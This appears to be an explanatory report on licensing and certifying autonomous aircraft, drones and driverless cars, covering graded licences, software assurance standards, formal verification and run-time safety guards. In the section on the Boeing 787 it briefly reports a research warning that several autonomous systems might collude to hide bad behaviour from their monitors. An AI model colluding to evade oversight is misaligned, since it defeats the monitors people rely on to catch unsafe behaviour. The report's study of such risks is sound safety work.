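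The combination of strong wind and trees needs its own evidence because the two hazards interact. Suppose the drone's planned path stays 8 metres from any tree, and a strong wind can push the drone 10 metres off course. It will pass tests in strong wind over open fields, where a 10-metre error does no harm. It will also pass tests among trees in light wind, where it stays close to its path. But it could crash in a strong wind among trees, even though it passed both sets of tests.

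A restricted licence can also let a useful system enter service sooner. Tate and colleagues imagine a surveillance drone that its developers intend eventually to fly by day or night, in all weathers and with several sensors. The authority might first license it to take ordinary and infrared images on calm, clear days. If that is useful enough, the drone can enter service, and its flights will supply evidence for a wider licence. If the authority instead had to approve every intended use at once, the drone would stay on the ground until the developers had solved the hardest problems.

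The same approach works for the degree of human control. An authority could license a drone to fly under an operator's close direction before licensing it to act alone. Successful flights under direction would add some confidence that the drone could operate safely alone, but they would provide little evidence of how well it would make the choices that the operator had made for it.

Graded licences help only when a system's failures depend on conditions that the licence can restrict. In their companion volume, Tate and colleagues distinguish a system that works reliably over a continuous range of temperatures or wind speeds from one that works 90% of the time and fails the other 10% for no apparent reason. If a drone fails only in winds above 20 knots, an authority can make it much safer by licensing it only for lower winds. But no weather limit will help if the drone fails on one flight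 in ten whatever the weather. An authority therefore needs to know what causes the failures, as well as how often they occur, before it issues a limited licence.

The limits also have to be measurable during operation. A licence for light winds is useful only if the operator or the drone can measure the wind. A drone already in the air also needs a safe way to return when the wind rises above the limit.

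### The test arrangement

Tate and colleagues propose a test arrangement with three parts. A behavioural model contains the standards and scoring methods for good behaviour (the "normative oracles"), with as many as possible written as software. An embedded software testbed runs the system's real code in a virtual or partly virtual environment. Physical examples of the system run the same code in the real world. The behavioural model is used to score behaviour in both the testbed and the physical system, so engineers can compare the results.

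The behavioural model describes, at a fairly high level, what good behaviour looks like in a given situation, without simulating the machine or its surroundings. For the reconnaissance drone, it might specify that the drone should photograph its target, stay clear of buildings and return with fuel to spare. The system itself determines how its sensors and motors achieve this.

Engineers can use the testbed before the whole system exists. They might first run the drone's real path planner, with the behavioural model standing in for the parts that interpret sensor data. If the drone plans a path into a building, the planner is at fault. They can then connect the real sensor software and repeat the test. A new failure would suggest a fault in the sensor software or in its connection to the planner. Later tests can add human operators and people playing adversaries, before the drone flies over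 real ground.

In the companion volume, Tate and colleagues explain that the most useful standards for this work are also the hardest to write. For a driverless car, these standards describe the habits of good driving, such as not hesitating too long at a green light and not choosing a route with many left turns (which cross oncoming traffic in the United States) at busy times. A car that lacks these habits may be unfit for a licence even if it has no accidents.

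Developers also have to design the system with licensing in mind. Tate and colleagues suggest building the reasoning software in tiers, with more sophisticated behaviour in the higher tiers. An authority could then license the simpler tiers first. This only works if developers choose the structure early. Making a system easier to test may also mean giving up some of its abilities.

The test arrangement also needs testing, because the behavioural model, the simulations and the dependability cases can all contain errors and omissions, as Tate and colleagues acknowledge. A mistake in the behavioural model is especially dangerous because the same bad behaviour could go undetected both in the testbed and in flight.

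### Combining licences for components

Testing a complete system from scratch for every new use is slow and expensive. Tate and colleagues would therefore like to license components separately and combine the results. Evidence that a navigation module performed well in one drone could then count towards licensing another drone with the same module.

For this to work, each component has to deliver what the next one needs. The companion volume gives an example specification for the self-driving lorry at a stop sign. The detection software must find more than 99.999% of signs at a range of 50 metres. The software that works out a sign's position needs that rate at only 40 metres, which leaves a margin of 10 metres. The car detector must work at 200 metres, and the software that tracks cars needs it to work only at 150.

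The conditions on the licences must also match. If a lorry's navigation software works on any terrain but its drivetrain can handle only smooth tarmac, the lorry needs a licence restricted to smooth tarmac. More generally, if A, B and C are the sets of conditions in which three essential components work, the lorry's licence can cover at most A ∩ B ∩ C, the conditions common to all three.

Staying within the shared conditions still doesn't guarantee safety. Tate and colleagues describe a delivery drone with one licensed module for finding its position and another for planning paths. The planner follows major roads well and avoids fixed obstacles such as trees and wires. Both modules may have passed all their tests, but the drone could hit a car coming along the road, because neither licence required it to detect and avoid moving objects. The obstacle case above has the same gap.

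In 2016 nobody had a general method for finding such gaps. Tate and colleagues wrote that engineers still needed a common language for licence requirements, as well as ways to describe how components depend on one another and to show that the requirements were complete enough to combine. Safety research was ahead of research on other kinds of dependability, but even it offered few concrete ways to generate the arguments, turn module licences into a system licence or design efficient tests.

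Tate and colleagues also wrote that developers needed better ways to translate requirements from ordinary language into standards that software could check, and to judge how much confidence a mixture of proofs, test results and other evidence justifies. They concluded that progress up to then was insufficient to support putting autonomous systems that learn into service. They proposed a research programme as well as a way of issuing licences, and an authority could not have adopted the scheme as it stood.

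### Grading software like a trainee pilot

*Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms* (Livermore and Leonard, 2020), a US Air Force handbook for testers, recommends a "Pilot Training Approach" as one of five principles for testing autonomy. Air Force testers, too, had traditionally assumed that the pilot was already trained, so the handbook suggests that they evaluate the software with methods adapted from pilot training.

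A sample grade sheet is based on the syllabus that prepares pilots for a unit's missions. It has 12 elements, including communication, risk management, decision making, navigation, awareness of terrain and weather, use of weapons and handling of emergencies. An evaluator grades the system on each element from 0, for a significant lack of ability, to 4, for performance above the desired level. A 3 means the system did the task as well as required, without help. The evaluator can also record that the system did not perform an element.

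The sheet has a separate grade for dangerous performance. A single "Dangerous" fails the test and ends it immediately, so a system can't compensate for unsafe flying with excellent navigation. Livermore and Leonard would let evaluators fail a system that decides too slowly, flies uncomfortably close to an airspace boundary or behaves unpredictably near crewed aircraft, without waiting for a collision or a broken limit. An evaluator with this authority could have failed the UH-1 for choosing a landing spot close to people, even though the contract allowed it.

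Such judgements may vary between evaluators, so Livermore and Leonard suggest collecting ratings from several, perhaps instructors from different units. They also acknowledge that the grades were meant for people, who can receive feedback from the evaluator between flights. A trainee can act on a comment such as "you left that decision too late", but with software, developers usually have to find the cause, change the code and test it again. They describe the handbook as general guidance rather than detailed instructions.

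The grade sheet fills part of the gap that Tate and colleagues left, because it gives examiners something to use on a test flight. But it doesn't include a way to judge how a navigation grade of 3 on one flight should affect confidence in the next. In IDA's scheme, the grades would be one kind of evidence in a dependability case, alongside simulations, proofs and operating records.

### Task-based certification

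In September 2025 the Department of Defense included a similar idea, task-based certification, in its guidebook for people who test autonomous systems. A system would gain certificates for specific tasks in limited operations and add more as it matured, much as people gain qualifications in stages during training. Testers would focus less on checking each requirement separately and more on whether the system can do the tasks its mission requires.

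To certify a task, testers first break it into smaller ones. They then create realistic scenarios with different environments, threats and unexpected events, and choose measures such as accuracy, completion time and safety. After each round they can adjust both the system and the scenarios. They do not certify the system for any task in which it has not proved trustworthy enough. Like IDA's licence, this certificate covers mission performance as well as safety.

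The guidebook also recommends human performance standards, which use the proficiency the military already expects of its operators as a baseline for the machine. If a pilot must complete a task within a certain time and to a certain accuracy, the software should do at least as well. Testers can then use a familiar benchmark instead of inventing a new one for every task.

However, a suitable human standard may not exist. The armed forces have standards for landing a helicopter, but it is hard to say whose performance should set the standard for a swarm of 50 drones. The Department of Defense also notes that some human standards need expert interpretation, which can make evaluations less consistent, and that others may be hard to adapt to new capabilities. Its tools for applying these standards were still in development when it published the guidebook.

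Task-based certification has drawbacks. According to the Department of Defense, realistic scenarios and suitable measures are complex and slow to develop, and testers may need substantial simulation tools, test sites and expertise. Grading is partly subjective, particularly when a task requires complex decisions. The method also assumes that the system will keep improving and gaining abilities, which some applications don't need. A single approval could be cheaper for a machine with one simple job in one place.

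No military programme appears to have issued the kind of licence IDA proposed. The guidebook's account of task-based certification names no system that has received a certificate, and it refers readers to a 2014 paper on requirements for information systems for more information. Permits for driverless cars and approvals for civil drones can also restrict a machine to certain places and conditions, but they come under separate rules. Without a licensed military system to study, nobody can yet compare the accident record of machines approved in stages with that of machines approved all at once.

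## The alternatives of proving the design and limiting it in operation

Testing always leaves some situations untried, so some engineers would instead approve a safety-critical machine by inspecting its design, which may contain flaws that test flights don't expose. Others would leave the complex controller unproven and add a simple guard that takes over before the machine breaks a safety limit. Either method can supply evidence for IDA's licence or serve as an alternative basis for approval.

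### From requirement to code to test

Aviation authorities already approve software largely by inspecting how developers specified, wrote and checked it. The usual standard is DO-178C (2011), published by the US standards body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. Developers first work out how serious a software failure would be, which determines which of five levels applies. Level A, the strictest, is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. At stricter levels, developers must meet more objectives, and people who did not write the software must do more of the checking.

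Suppose the UH-1's landing software had to meet Level A. The developers would start with a requirement such as "do not land on a slope of 3 degrees or more" and divide it into detailed ones: calculate the slope from the laser scan, compare it with the limit, and reject the spot if it is too steep. They would link each detailed requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. Because the links can be followed in both directions, an inspector could find requirements that were never coded, as well as code that serves no requirement and might do something unintended in flight.

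Developers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercised the code. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software accepts a landing spot only when it is large enough, flat enough and clear of obstacles, there are eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough: one where all three conditions hold, and one for each condition failing alone. If a programmer forgot the slope check, the software would accept the steep spot and fail that test. With ten such conditions, the developers need 11 tests instead of the 1,024 that would cover every combination.

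This is a demanding way to find mistakes in code, but it doesn't check whether the requirements are right. Even if the UH-1's developers had traced every line of their software to the contract, the helicopter would still not have landed beside the Marines' sandbags.

### What a proof can establish

Even well-chosen tests check a system's behaviour for only a sample of the states and inputs it could meet. Exhaustive verification means checking all of them, and engineers attempt it with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Tate and colleagues review the two main ones, theorem proving and model checking, in their companion volume.

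In theorem proving, an engineer states what must be true before a piece of software runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition), then proves that the postcondition will always hold if the precondition did. For a braking routine, the precondition might be that the vehicle is farther from a wall than its stopping distance, and the postcondition that it stops before the wall. The proof covers every speed and distance that satisfy the precondition, including combinations nobody would have thought to test. Preconditions also translate easily into licence conditions. For example, the licence should require a dry road if the proof assumes one.

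The early version of this method worked only for programs that finish. Control software runs indefinitely and reacts to events, so in 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed specifying it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. Engineers can express both safety and liveness properties in it.

A model checker is a program that searches every state a model of the system can reach. If it finds a state that violates the requirement, it returns the steps that led there, called a counterexample. A small model of the landing software might have three modes (searching, descending and on the ground), a landing zone that is either clear or blocked, and the requirement that the helicopter never touches down in a blocked zone. The model checker would soon return a counterexample in which the software scans a clear zone, the helicopter descends,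 a vehicle drives in after the last scan, and the helicopter lands on it. To cover this case, the engineers only have to let the zone change from clear to blocked at any moment, whereas the testers at Quantico had to think of driving a golf cart into it.

The search becomes enormous as the model grows. A system with 60 yes-or-no variables has up to 2⁶⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a million a second would need more than 36,000 years. Researchers reduced the work by treating large groups of states together, and by 1992 they could check some systems with 10²⁰ states. Division errors in Intel's Pentium chip prompted a wave of funding for automatic checks on hardware. Microsoft later built a model checker into its tools for writing Windows device drivers.

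Autonomous systems also behave partly at random, because their sensors are noisy and the world is unpredictable. If engineers can put probabilities into the model, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of a failure. Otherwise they can simulate the system many times and count failures, although a failure that happens once in a million runs will take, on average, a million simulations to appear.

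In 2016 the companion volume called these methods the only way to robustly verify autonomous decision-making. It argued that a proof covers how the software reaches its decisions, while a test records only what it decided on one occasion. Several authorities can also check the same proof independently. But the review acknowledges that formal verification is slow, and in many cases intractable even for small autonomous systems. An authority that required complete proofs would therefore have had to refuse most of the machines submitted for approval.

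A proof also holds only for its model and specification. Tate and colleagues give the example of a robot's path planner. Engineers might prove that the code implements the planning algorithm as designed, but they would still need to show that the algorithm finds acceptable paths in the conditions the licence covers. Similarly, if the model of a landing zone contains no overhead wires, a proof that the helicopter never hits an obstacle doesn't cover wires.

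### Learned components and the unfinished standard

An image-recognition network multiplies the numbers in a picture by a large set of weights, which are numbers that developers obtain by training the network on examples. The code that does the multiplication is short, and developers can trace and test it in the usual way. But the network's behaviour depends on the weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests run reveals little, because a single picture can run almost every line.

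A proof also needs a complete specification, and nobody can write "there is a person in the landing zone" as a formula about pixels. Engineers can prove narrower properties, for instance that no small change in brightness will alter the network's answer for a particular picture, but that proof doesn't cover other pictures.

Systems that continue to learn in service are even harder to verify, because each change could invalidate the earlier proof. Tate and colleagues suggest automatically converting what the system has learned into a simpler model with a fixed list of states, which a model checker could examine again after each change. No such technique was available when they wrote.

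Aviation's standards bodies have accepted that they need a new standard for AI. SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked on one together since 2019. They began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish how and why authorities can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. The new standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning.

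ED-324 is running late. A draft went out for public comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

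Regulators have meanwhile issued their own guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine-learning applications in 2024 and opened a consultation on a regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning. The distinction is useful because inspectors can at least examine and test a network whose weights no longer change.

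### A simple guard around a complex controller

Supporters of run-time assurance would leave the network unproven. In 2015 the Department of Defense observed that automated systems relied on a human operator as their final monitor, kill switch and means of recovery, and that this would stop being feasible or safe as the systems became more autonomous. It wanted ways to limit learning systems during operation, so that the armed forces could use them without exhaustive testing. The best-known design is Simplex, and most versions have similar parts.

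One example is a delivery rover that must stay inside a fenced test site. Its complex controller, which may contain a neural network, sets a speed and direction several times a second. A monitor reads the rover's position and speed and calculates whether the rover could still stop before the fence after carrying out the next command. If it could, a switch passes the command to the motors.

If it could not, the switch disconnects the complex controller and connects a recovery controller, which does only one thing, such as braking as hard as possible. Once the rover is safe, a simple baseline controller takes over, which can drive slowly back to base but is much worse at deliveries. (Some designs use one controller for both recovery and baseline driving.) The switch should return control to the complex controller only when the rover is well inside the fence. If it did so at the same point where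 it had disconnected that controller, the rover could jerk back and forth between the complex and recovery controllers.

Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the two simple controllers, but not the neural network. They might prove that the rover never crosses the fence, whatever commands the network gives. Formal methods suit this task because the guard is small enough to verify and its requirement is easy to state.

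### When the guard must act

The monitor needs to know the last point at which braking will still work. Let *v* be the rover's speed, *t* the delay between detecting the problem and applying the brakes, *a* the rate at which the brakes slow it, and *e* the largest error in its measured position. The guard must act as soon as the measured distance to the fence falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e.

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, the rover travels 10 metres before it starts to brake. If it slows by 4 metres per second every second, it needs another 50 metres to stop. With a position error of up to 3 metres, the guard must act at least 63 metres from the fence.

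| Situation | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Position error | The guard must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, dry ground | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 3 m | 8.6 m |
| 20 m/s, dry ground | 10 m | 50 m | 3 m | 63 m |
| 40 m/s, dry ground | 20 m | 200 m | 3 m | 223 m |
| 20 m/s, wet ground that halves the braking | 10 m | 100 m | 3 m | 113 m |
| 20 m/s, dry ground, accelerating at 3 m/s² during the delay | 10.4 m | 57.8 m | 3 m | 71.2 m |

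The last row matters because the complex controller still has control during the half-second delay, and nobody has proved that it won't accelerate. If it does, a guard that acted at 63 metres would be too late. The engineers have to allow for the worst command the controller could give in that time.

Wet ground causes a bigger error. If the guard acts 63 metres from the fence but the rover needs 110 metres to stop, the rover will end up 47 metres beyond the fence even if its position reading was exact. The engineers must therefore measure the grip of the ground, assume the worst, or restrict the licence to dry weather. If they assume the worst, the guard will act at 113 metres even on dry ground, and will often interrupt a rover that was in no danger. The complex controller can avoid these interruptions by slowing down near the fence, since at 5 metres per second the rover can come within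 9 metres of it.

The rover's hazard is easy to guard against because its monitor can measure the distance to the fence, and stopping is safe. Many hazards don't meet those two conditions. A monitor can't keep a helicopter off soft ground if its sensors can't tell soft ground from firm. Tate and colleagues also warn that some checks need more computing equipment than a small aircraft can carry. Even a perfect monitor can't help when every option is bad, such as when a car detects a child in the road too late to stop and has a lorry on one side and a wall on the other.

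### TACE on the test ranges

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments), a safety system for US military test ranges, where engineers need to fly autonomous aircraft before anyone knows how they will behave. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D’Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes its on-board Watchdog, a processor that can take control of the autopilot from the autonomy software.

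Before the flight, the test director sets the limits and the aircraft's response to breaking each one. The Watchdog compares the aircraft's telemetry with the limits and receives information about other vehicles, real or simulated, over a radio link. When the aircraft breaks a limit, the Watchdog takes control and sends its own commands to the autopilot. The director can then resume the test, repeat it or move on to another, and an operator can fly the aircraft by remote control. Because the Watchdog acts only after a violation, the director has to set each limit short of the point of real danger, as with the rover's fence.

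Engineers tried TACE at Edwards Air Force Base in California on the Lynx, a small hand-launched aircraft. They ran the autonomy software and the Watchdog on separate Raspberry Pi computers, so that a fault in the software could not disable the Watchdog. Ten scenarios tested the limits on how close the Lynx could come to other aircraft, where it could fly and how it could manoeuvre (such as its maximum bank angle), as well as the response to a lost radio link.

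In one scenario, two Lynx aircraft searched together for a simulated ground vehicle. When one found it, the other flew over to help and came too close to the first. The Watchdogs stopped the search and sent the aircraft to different holding points. Using different points matters because the aircraft could collide if both Watchdogs sent them to the same place.

Lutz and colleagues report that the tests succeeded, but they don't give a rate of missed or unnecessary interventions. Ten planned scenarios can show that the mechanism works, but not how often it fails. Several of the researchers also came from the laboratory that developed TACE.

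The Edwards test team then moved to faster aircraft. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) reports that the team flew TACE in February 2019. In July, it tried TACE on a jet drone about 12 feet long that could reach 250 knots, whereas an earlier test that year had used an aircraft flying at 30 knots. According to *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety* (Casem), the team planned to let the drone fly itself out of bounds so that TACE would take over and bring it to a safe point.

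The difference in speed matters because an aeroplane can't stop at a boundary and has to turn. The radius of a level turn at a 45-degree bank is *v*²/*g*, where *v* is the speed and *g* is gravitational acceleration. This gives about 24 metres at 30 knots and 1,690 metres at 250 knots. A limit that gave the slow aircraft plenty of room to turn would be useless for the jet, so evidence from one doesn't automatically support a licence for the other.

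In August 2023 Johns Hopkins APL announced that TACE would be the safety watchdog for the test aircraft in Autonomy Prime, an air force programme for evaluating autonomy software. Engineers have also set safety limits on the AI pilots of the X-62A, a modified F-16.

### The F-16's automatic recovery system

The guard with the longest operational record is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on the piloted F-16 in 2014. It is meant to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground, which usually happens when the aircraft is working but the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. US Air Force F-16s had 34 such accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to an air force article on DefenceTalk.

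Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When almost no margin remains, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers made it wait that long so it would not interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. The system needs no information about why the aircraft is diving, so the same principle could work when an autonomous controller is faulty. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the system took over, in one case at about 2,600 feet.

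Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in 12 incidents. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the company gave the same totals as minimums when it announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is also preparing to install it on two types of carrier aircraft.

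This count of saves is good evidence that a guard can rescue an aircraft from a failing controller in real operations, but it isn't a success rate because it leaves out the occasions when the system should have acted and didn't. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but that figure describes the system's capability and doesn't come from the count.

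The record would also be a poor guide to the crash rate of an autonomous aircraft that needed rescuing more often. Suppose a guard fails once in every 1,000 emergencies. If a trained pilot causes an emergency once in 100,000 flights, there will be one crash in 100 million flights. If new software causes an emergency once in 100 flights, there will be one crash in 100,000 flights with the same guard. The complex controller can stay unproven, but an authority still needs to know roughly how often that controller causes emergencies.

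This calculation assumes that the guard is no more likely to fail in an emergency than at any other time. An accident near Osan Air Base in South Korea on 6 May 2023 shows why that may be wrong. An F-16 lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds after taking off into cloud. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes how the fault corrupted the navigation data and made the pilot's main horizon display unreliable without a warning. The same power loss made Auto GCAS report a failure and disabled a related system that the pilot could have used to start an automatic recovery. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists Auto GCAS among the essential systems that began to fail in less than 30 seconds.

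The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected with minor injuries. Auto GCAS is designed to prevent this kind of crash, but the fault that misled the pilot had also made it unavailable. The Raspberry Pi arrangement at Edwards protects the Watchdog from faults in the autonomy software, but separate processors are not enough if they share a power supply or position sensor.

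### The Boeing 787's untested exception routine

Tate and colleagues apply the old question "Who will guard the guardians?" to run-time assurance, and answer that engineers must verify the monitor and the switch by other means. They also warn that a group of autonomous systems might collude to hide bad behaviour from their monitors, so a design that works for one machine would need adapting for several.

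The Boeing 787's untested routine for misaligned data packets is a small example of a safeguard that has no safeguard of its own. Runway Girl Network's *Why Boeing 787s are appearing to lose their way* (2015) explains that the aircraft's internal network delivered position data to the transponder in packets. When the latitude and longitude arrived in different packets, the transponder ignored them and calculated where the aircraft would be if it had kept the same heading and speed. It broadcast that position until a complete one arrived in a single packet.

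This would do little harm for a second or two on a straight course. But suppose an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second turned by 10 degrees just after the last complete position, and the next complete position took a minute to arrive. The broadcast position would then be about 2.6 kilometres from the real one. Some 787s did appear to leave their track and then jump back to it.

Tate and colleagues trace the fault to poor testing of the routine that handled misaligned packets. The developers could have measured how often the routine started, how long it ran and how far the broadcast position drifted, then set a limit for each. In *Boeing 787 position flaw*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2015) suspected a gap in the requirements. A contact at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had looked at the specification and found that it covered missing position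 data but was not very specific about erroneous data. Ladkin was guessing at the cause, but the two explanations are compatible, because without a requirement for the routine, the developers would have had nothing to trace to its code and no standard to test it against.

### Evidence for a licence, and grounds for refusing one

For the rover, engineers could combine both approaches in one dependability case. A proof would show that the guard's rule keeps the rover inside the fence, assuming certain values for the delay, the braking and the position error. Track tests would check those values on different surfaces. The testers could also cut the power, corrupt the position data and send the rover bad commands. Being able to stage emergencies is one of the main practical advantages of a guard, since the testers don't have to wait for the neural network to make a rare mistake. Lowman and Van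 Besien (2017) discuss formal verification of the safety models inside TACE's Watchdog.

The authority could then write the proof's assumptions into the licence, limiting the rover to surfaces where its brakes perform as the proof requires. It could also require the rover to return to base if the guard reports a fault. If IDA's reconnaissance drone were licensed only for light winds, a guard that measured the wind could enforce that limit by bringing the drone home when the wind strengthened.

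An engineer who insisted on design assurance would refuse a licence if safety depended on a learned component with no traceable requirements, no matter how many flights had succeeded. The same engineer might accept the rover, because its safety depends on the guard rather than the network. But the UH-1 has to land, so its guard would need to recognise people, wires and soft ground. If only a neural network can do that, the guard itself would depend on an unproven component.

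A supporter of run-time assurance would refuse a licence wherever the guard lacked a reliable way to detect the danger or a safe way out of it. They would not consider the UH-1's single landing in thick dust at Twentynine Palms enough to license others. They would want evidence that the sensors can detect an obstacle through the dust, and that the helicopter can still climb away from the height at which they detect it.

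## Whether a pilot-style test works for a machine

Engineers can't yet use proofs and guards to determine whether a neural network will recognise people, wires and soft ground from the air. Nobody has proved that a human pilot will recognise them either. Instead, an examiner watches the pilot do a sample of tasks and infers how the pilot will handle the rest. Engineers disagree about whether an examiner can make the same inference about software.

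### The argument from the check ride

Mark Roboff made the case for a pilot-style test in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, when he chaired SAE's G-34 committee. He points out that nobody measures a pilot's neurons during a check ride, and nobody would know how to interpret the readings. The authorities rely on ground school, flight training and the check ride instead. A neural network is just as hard to interpret, so Roboff suggests approving it in a similar way. Its training data would correspond to ground school, and simulators and test procedures would correspond to the check ride. The authority would ask whether the data represented the real world well enough and how demanding the simulators and test procedures had to be.

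*To Certify or Qualify AI* (Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber, 2025) contrasts how aircraft and pilots are tested. Testers have to try an aircraft in every environment where it might operate, and its approval then lasts as long as its owner maintains it and makes no major alteration. A pilot's test covers only a sample of the situations the pilot could meet, chosen to probe judgement. Pilots also take tests every year, because nobody can tell objectively whether a pilot has changed. The paper leaves open which approach suits AI. Software resembles a pilot in the number of situations it can meet, but it resembles an aircraft in that its developers can know exactly when it changes.

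Roboff's argument holds only if a good performance on the sample means as much for a machine as for a person. Someone who lands well in a crosswind at one airfield can probably do so at another, because people learn the general skill. A network could have learned to rely on the markings of the first runway, in which case it would pass the same test but fail at the next airfield.

The comparison with a brain also understates how much an examiner can learn about a machine. Engineers can record every number inside a network and run the same simulated landing a thousand times, changing only the light. Even if they can't explain the network's decisions, they can learn much more about how those decisions vary than an examiner could learn about a pilot's.

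### What examiners don't test in people

London and Danks write in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that a driverless car needs approval as both a vehicle and a driver. Vehicle standards set limits on performance in known conditions, such as how quickly a car must stop. A driving test covers the rules of the road and a simple course, on the assumption that a person who passes is able to drive almost anywhere.

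One of those abilities is recognising what kind of situation the car is in. With ordinary cruise control, the driver decides whether the road is suitable. An autonomous car has to decide this itself. London and Danks doubt that anyone can write a conventional performance standard for this ability, because such standards assume the situation is already known.

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Michael Fisher and colleagues list other abilities that examiners take for granted. The table uses their examples and extends their suggestions for testing.

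| What examiners assume about people | Example | A possible test for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| They can apply what they know | Software could memorise every answer in a written exam without being able to use any of them | Scenarios that the machine can handle only by applying the rule |
| They notice when something is wrong | A pilot recognises an unfamiliar noise as a bad sign | Faults that the developers did not know about in advance |
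| They know ordinary facts about people | Passengers need time to fasten their seat belts | Scenarios in which the fastest action ignores such a fact |
| They want to survive and don't want to hurt anyone | A pilot wouldn't crash on purpose | A proof of the software's priorities, if engineers can read them, or staged dilemmas |
| They know when to break a rule | A failing drone should leave its permitted area if the alternative is to crash among people | Emergencies in which obeying the rule causes more harm |

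Some human weaknesses need no test in a machine. Fisher and colleagues mention aggression, impulsiveness and a pilot's oversensitivity to criticism.

They also divide an autonomous system's behaviour into reactions, rules and principles. In aviation, these correspond roughly to the autopilot, the rules of the air, and airmanship, which is the judgement a pilot uses when no rule fits. A driving test mainly covers reactions and rules. In a check ride, the examiner must also assess judgement, but has time for only a few surprises. For other situations, the examiner relies on the pilot's training and on the fact that the pilot is human.

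Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this missing part of the test "being 16". In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020) and earlier posts, he points out that a 12-year-old who drives perfectly still can't get a licence. The minimum age stands in for caution in unpredictable situations and an understanding of consequences. A typical road test doesn't include a burst tyre or failed brakes, because examiners expect a reasonably mature person to work out what to do. Koopman argues that machine-learning systems are particularly bad at detecting situations they can't handle.

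Koopman and Wagner (2020) conclude in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that testing alone cannot assess this maturity in a machine. Koopman would instead assess it by requiring developers to show that they had designed the car with the rigour expected of other software that can kill people, with a road test to check their work.

The assumption about people may also be too generous. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* describes the public as presuming, "rightly or wrongly", that human drivers have the common sense to behave ethically in new situations. It proposes testing machines for this common sense rather than presuming they have it.

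Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy fighter pilot, raised a similar concern with congressional staff in 2018. Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research* (2018) reports her view that driverless cars lacked the flexibility of human drivers in dangerous situations. According to Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she also saw military accidents in which people and computers misunderstood each other. These accidents suggest another gap in the analogy, because an examiner who tested only the software would miss such failures.

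### What the supporters reply

Supporters of a driving test mostly see it as a minimum. Henry Liu, who runs Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, wants the US government to create a national test. He says in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) that it would keep poorly performing vehicles off the road, and that any company ready for large-scale deployment should pass easily. He accepts that no test could prevent every crash.

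Liu and Koopman would both keep a car that failed the test off the road, but they disagree about what a pass should permit. Koopman's objection is very strong if a pass allows the car to drive anywhere without supervision, but much weaker if the test is one item in a dependability case and the licence covers only certain roads. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) describes a more limited scheme like this, in which outside experts would also review the test scenarios and simulations, and the licence would limit the car's area, speed and conditions.

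Waymo's record is better evidence against the claim that a machine needs human maturity to be safe. In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Liu and his Mcity colleague Greg McGuire cite a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Nobody had shown that these cars had the judgement of a 16-year-old, but they may not have needed it on most journeys because they don't drink or deliberately speed. Liu and McGuire write that drinking and speeding are involved in as many as half of fatal crashes.

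Waymo helped to produce the study, and its cars drove only in selected cities. More importantly for the analogy, the figures come from years of operation. They show that a machine can be safe without behaving like a mature human, but not that an examiner could have identified the safe machine with a short test beforehand.

Another argument for an exam is that people understand it. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. In an AAA survey that Liu and McGuire cite, only 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car. But the familiarity could also mislead people into assuming that a car that has passed its driving test can do everything a licensed driver can, including things nobody tested.

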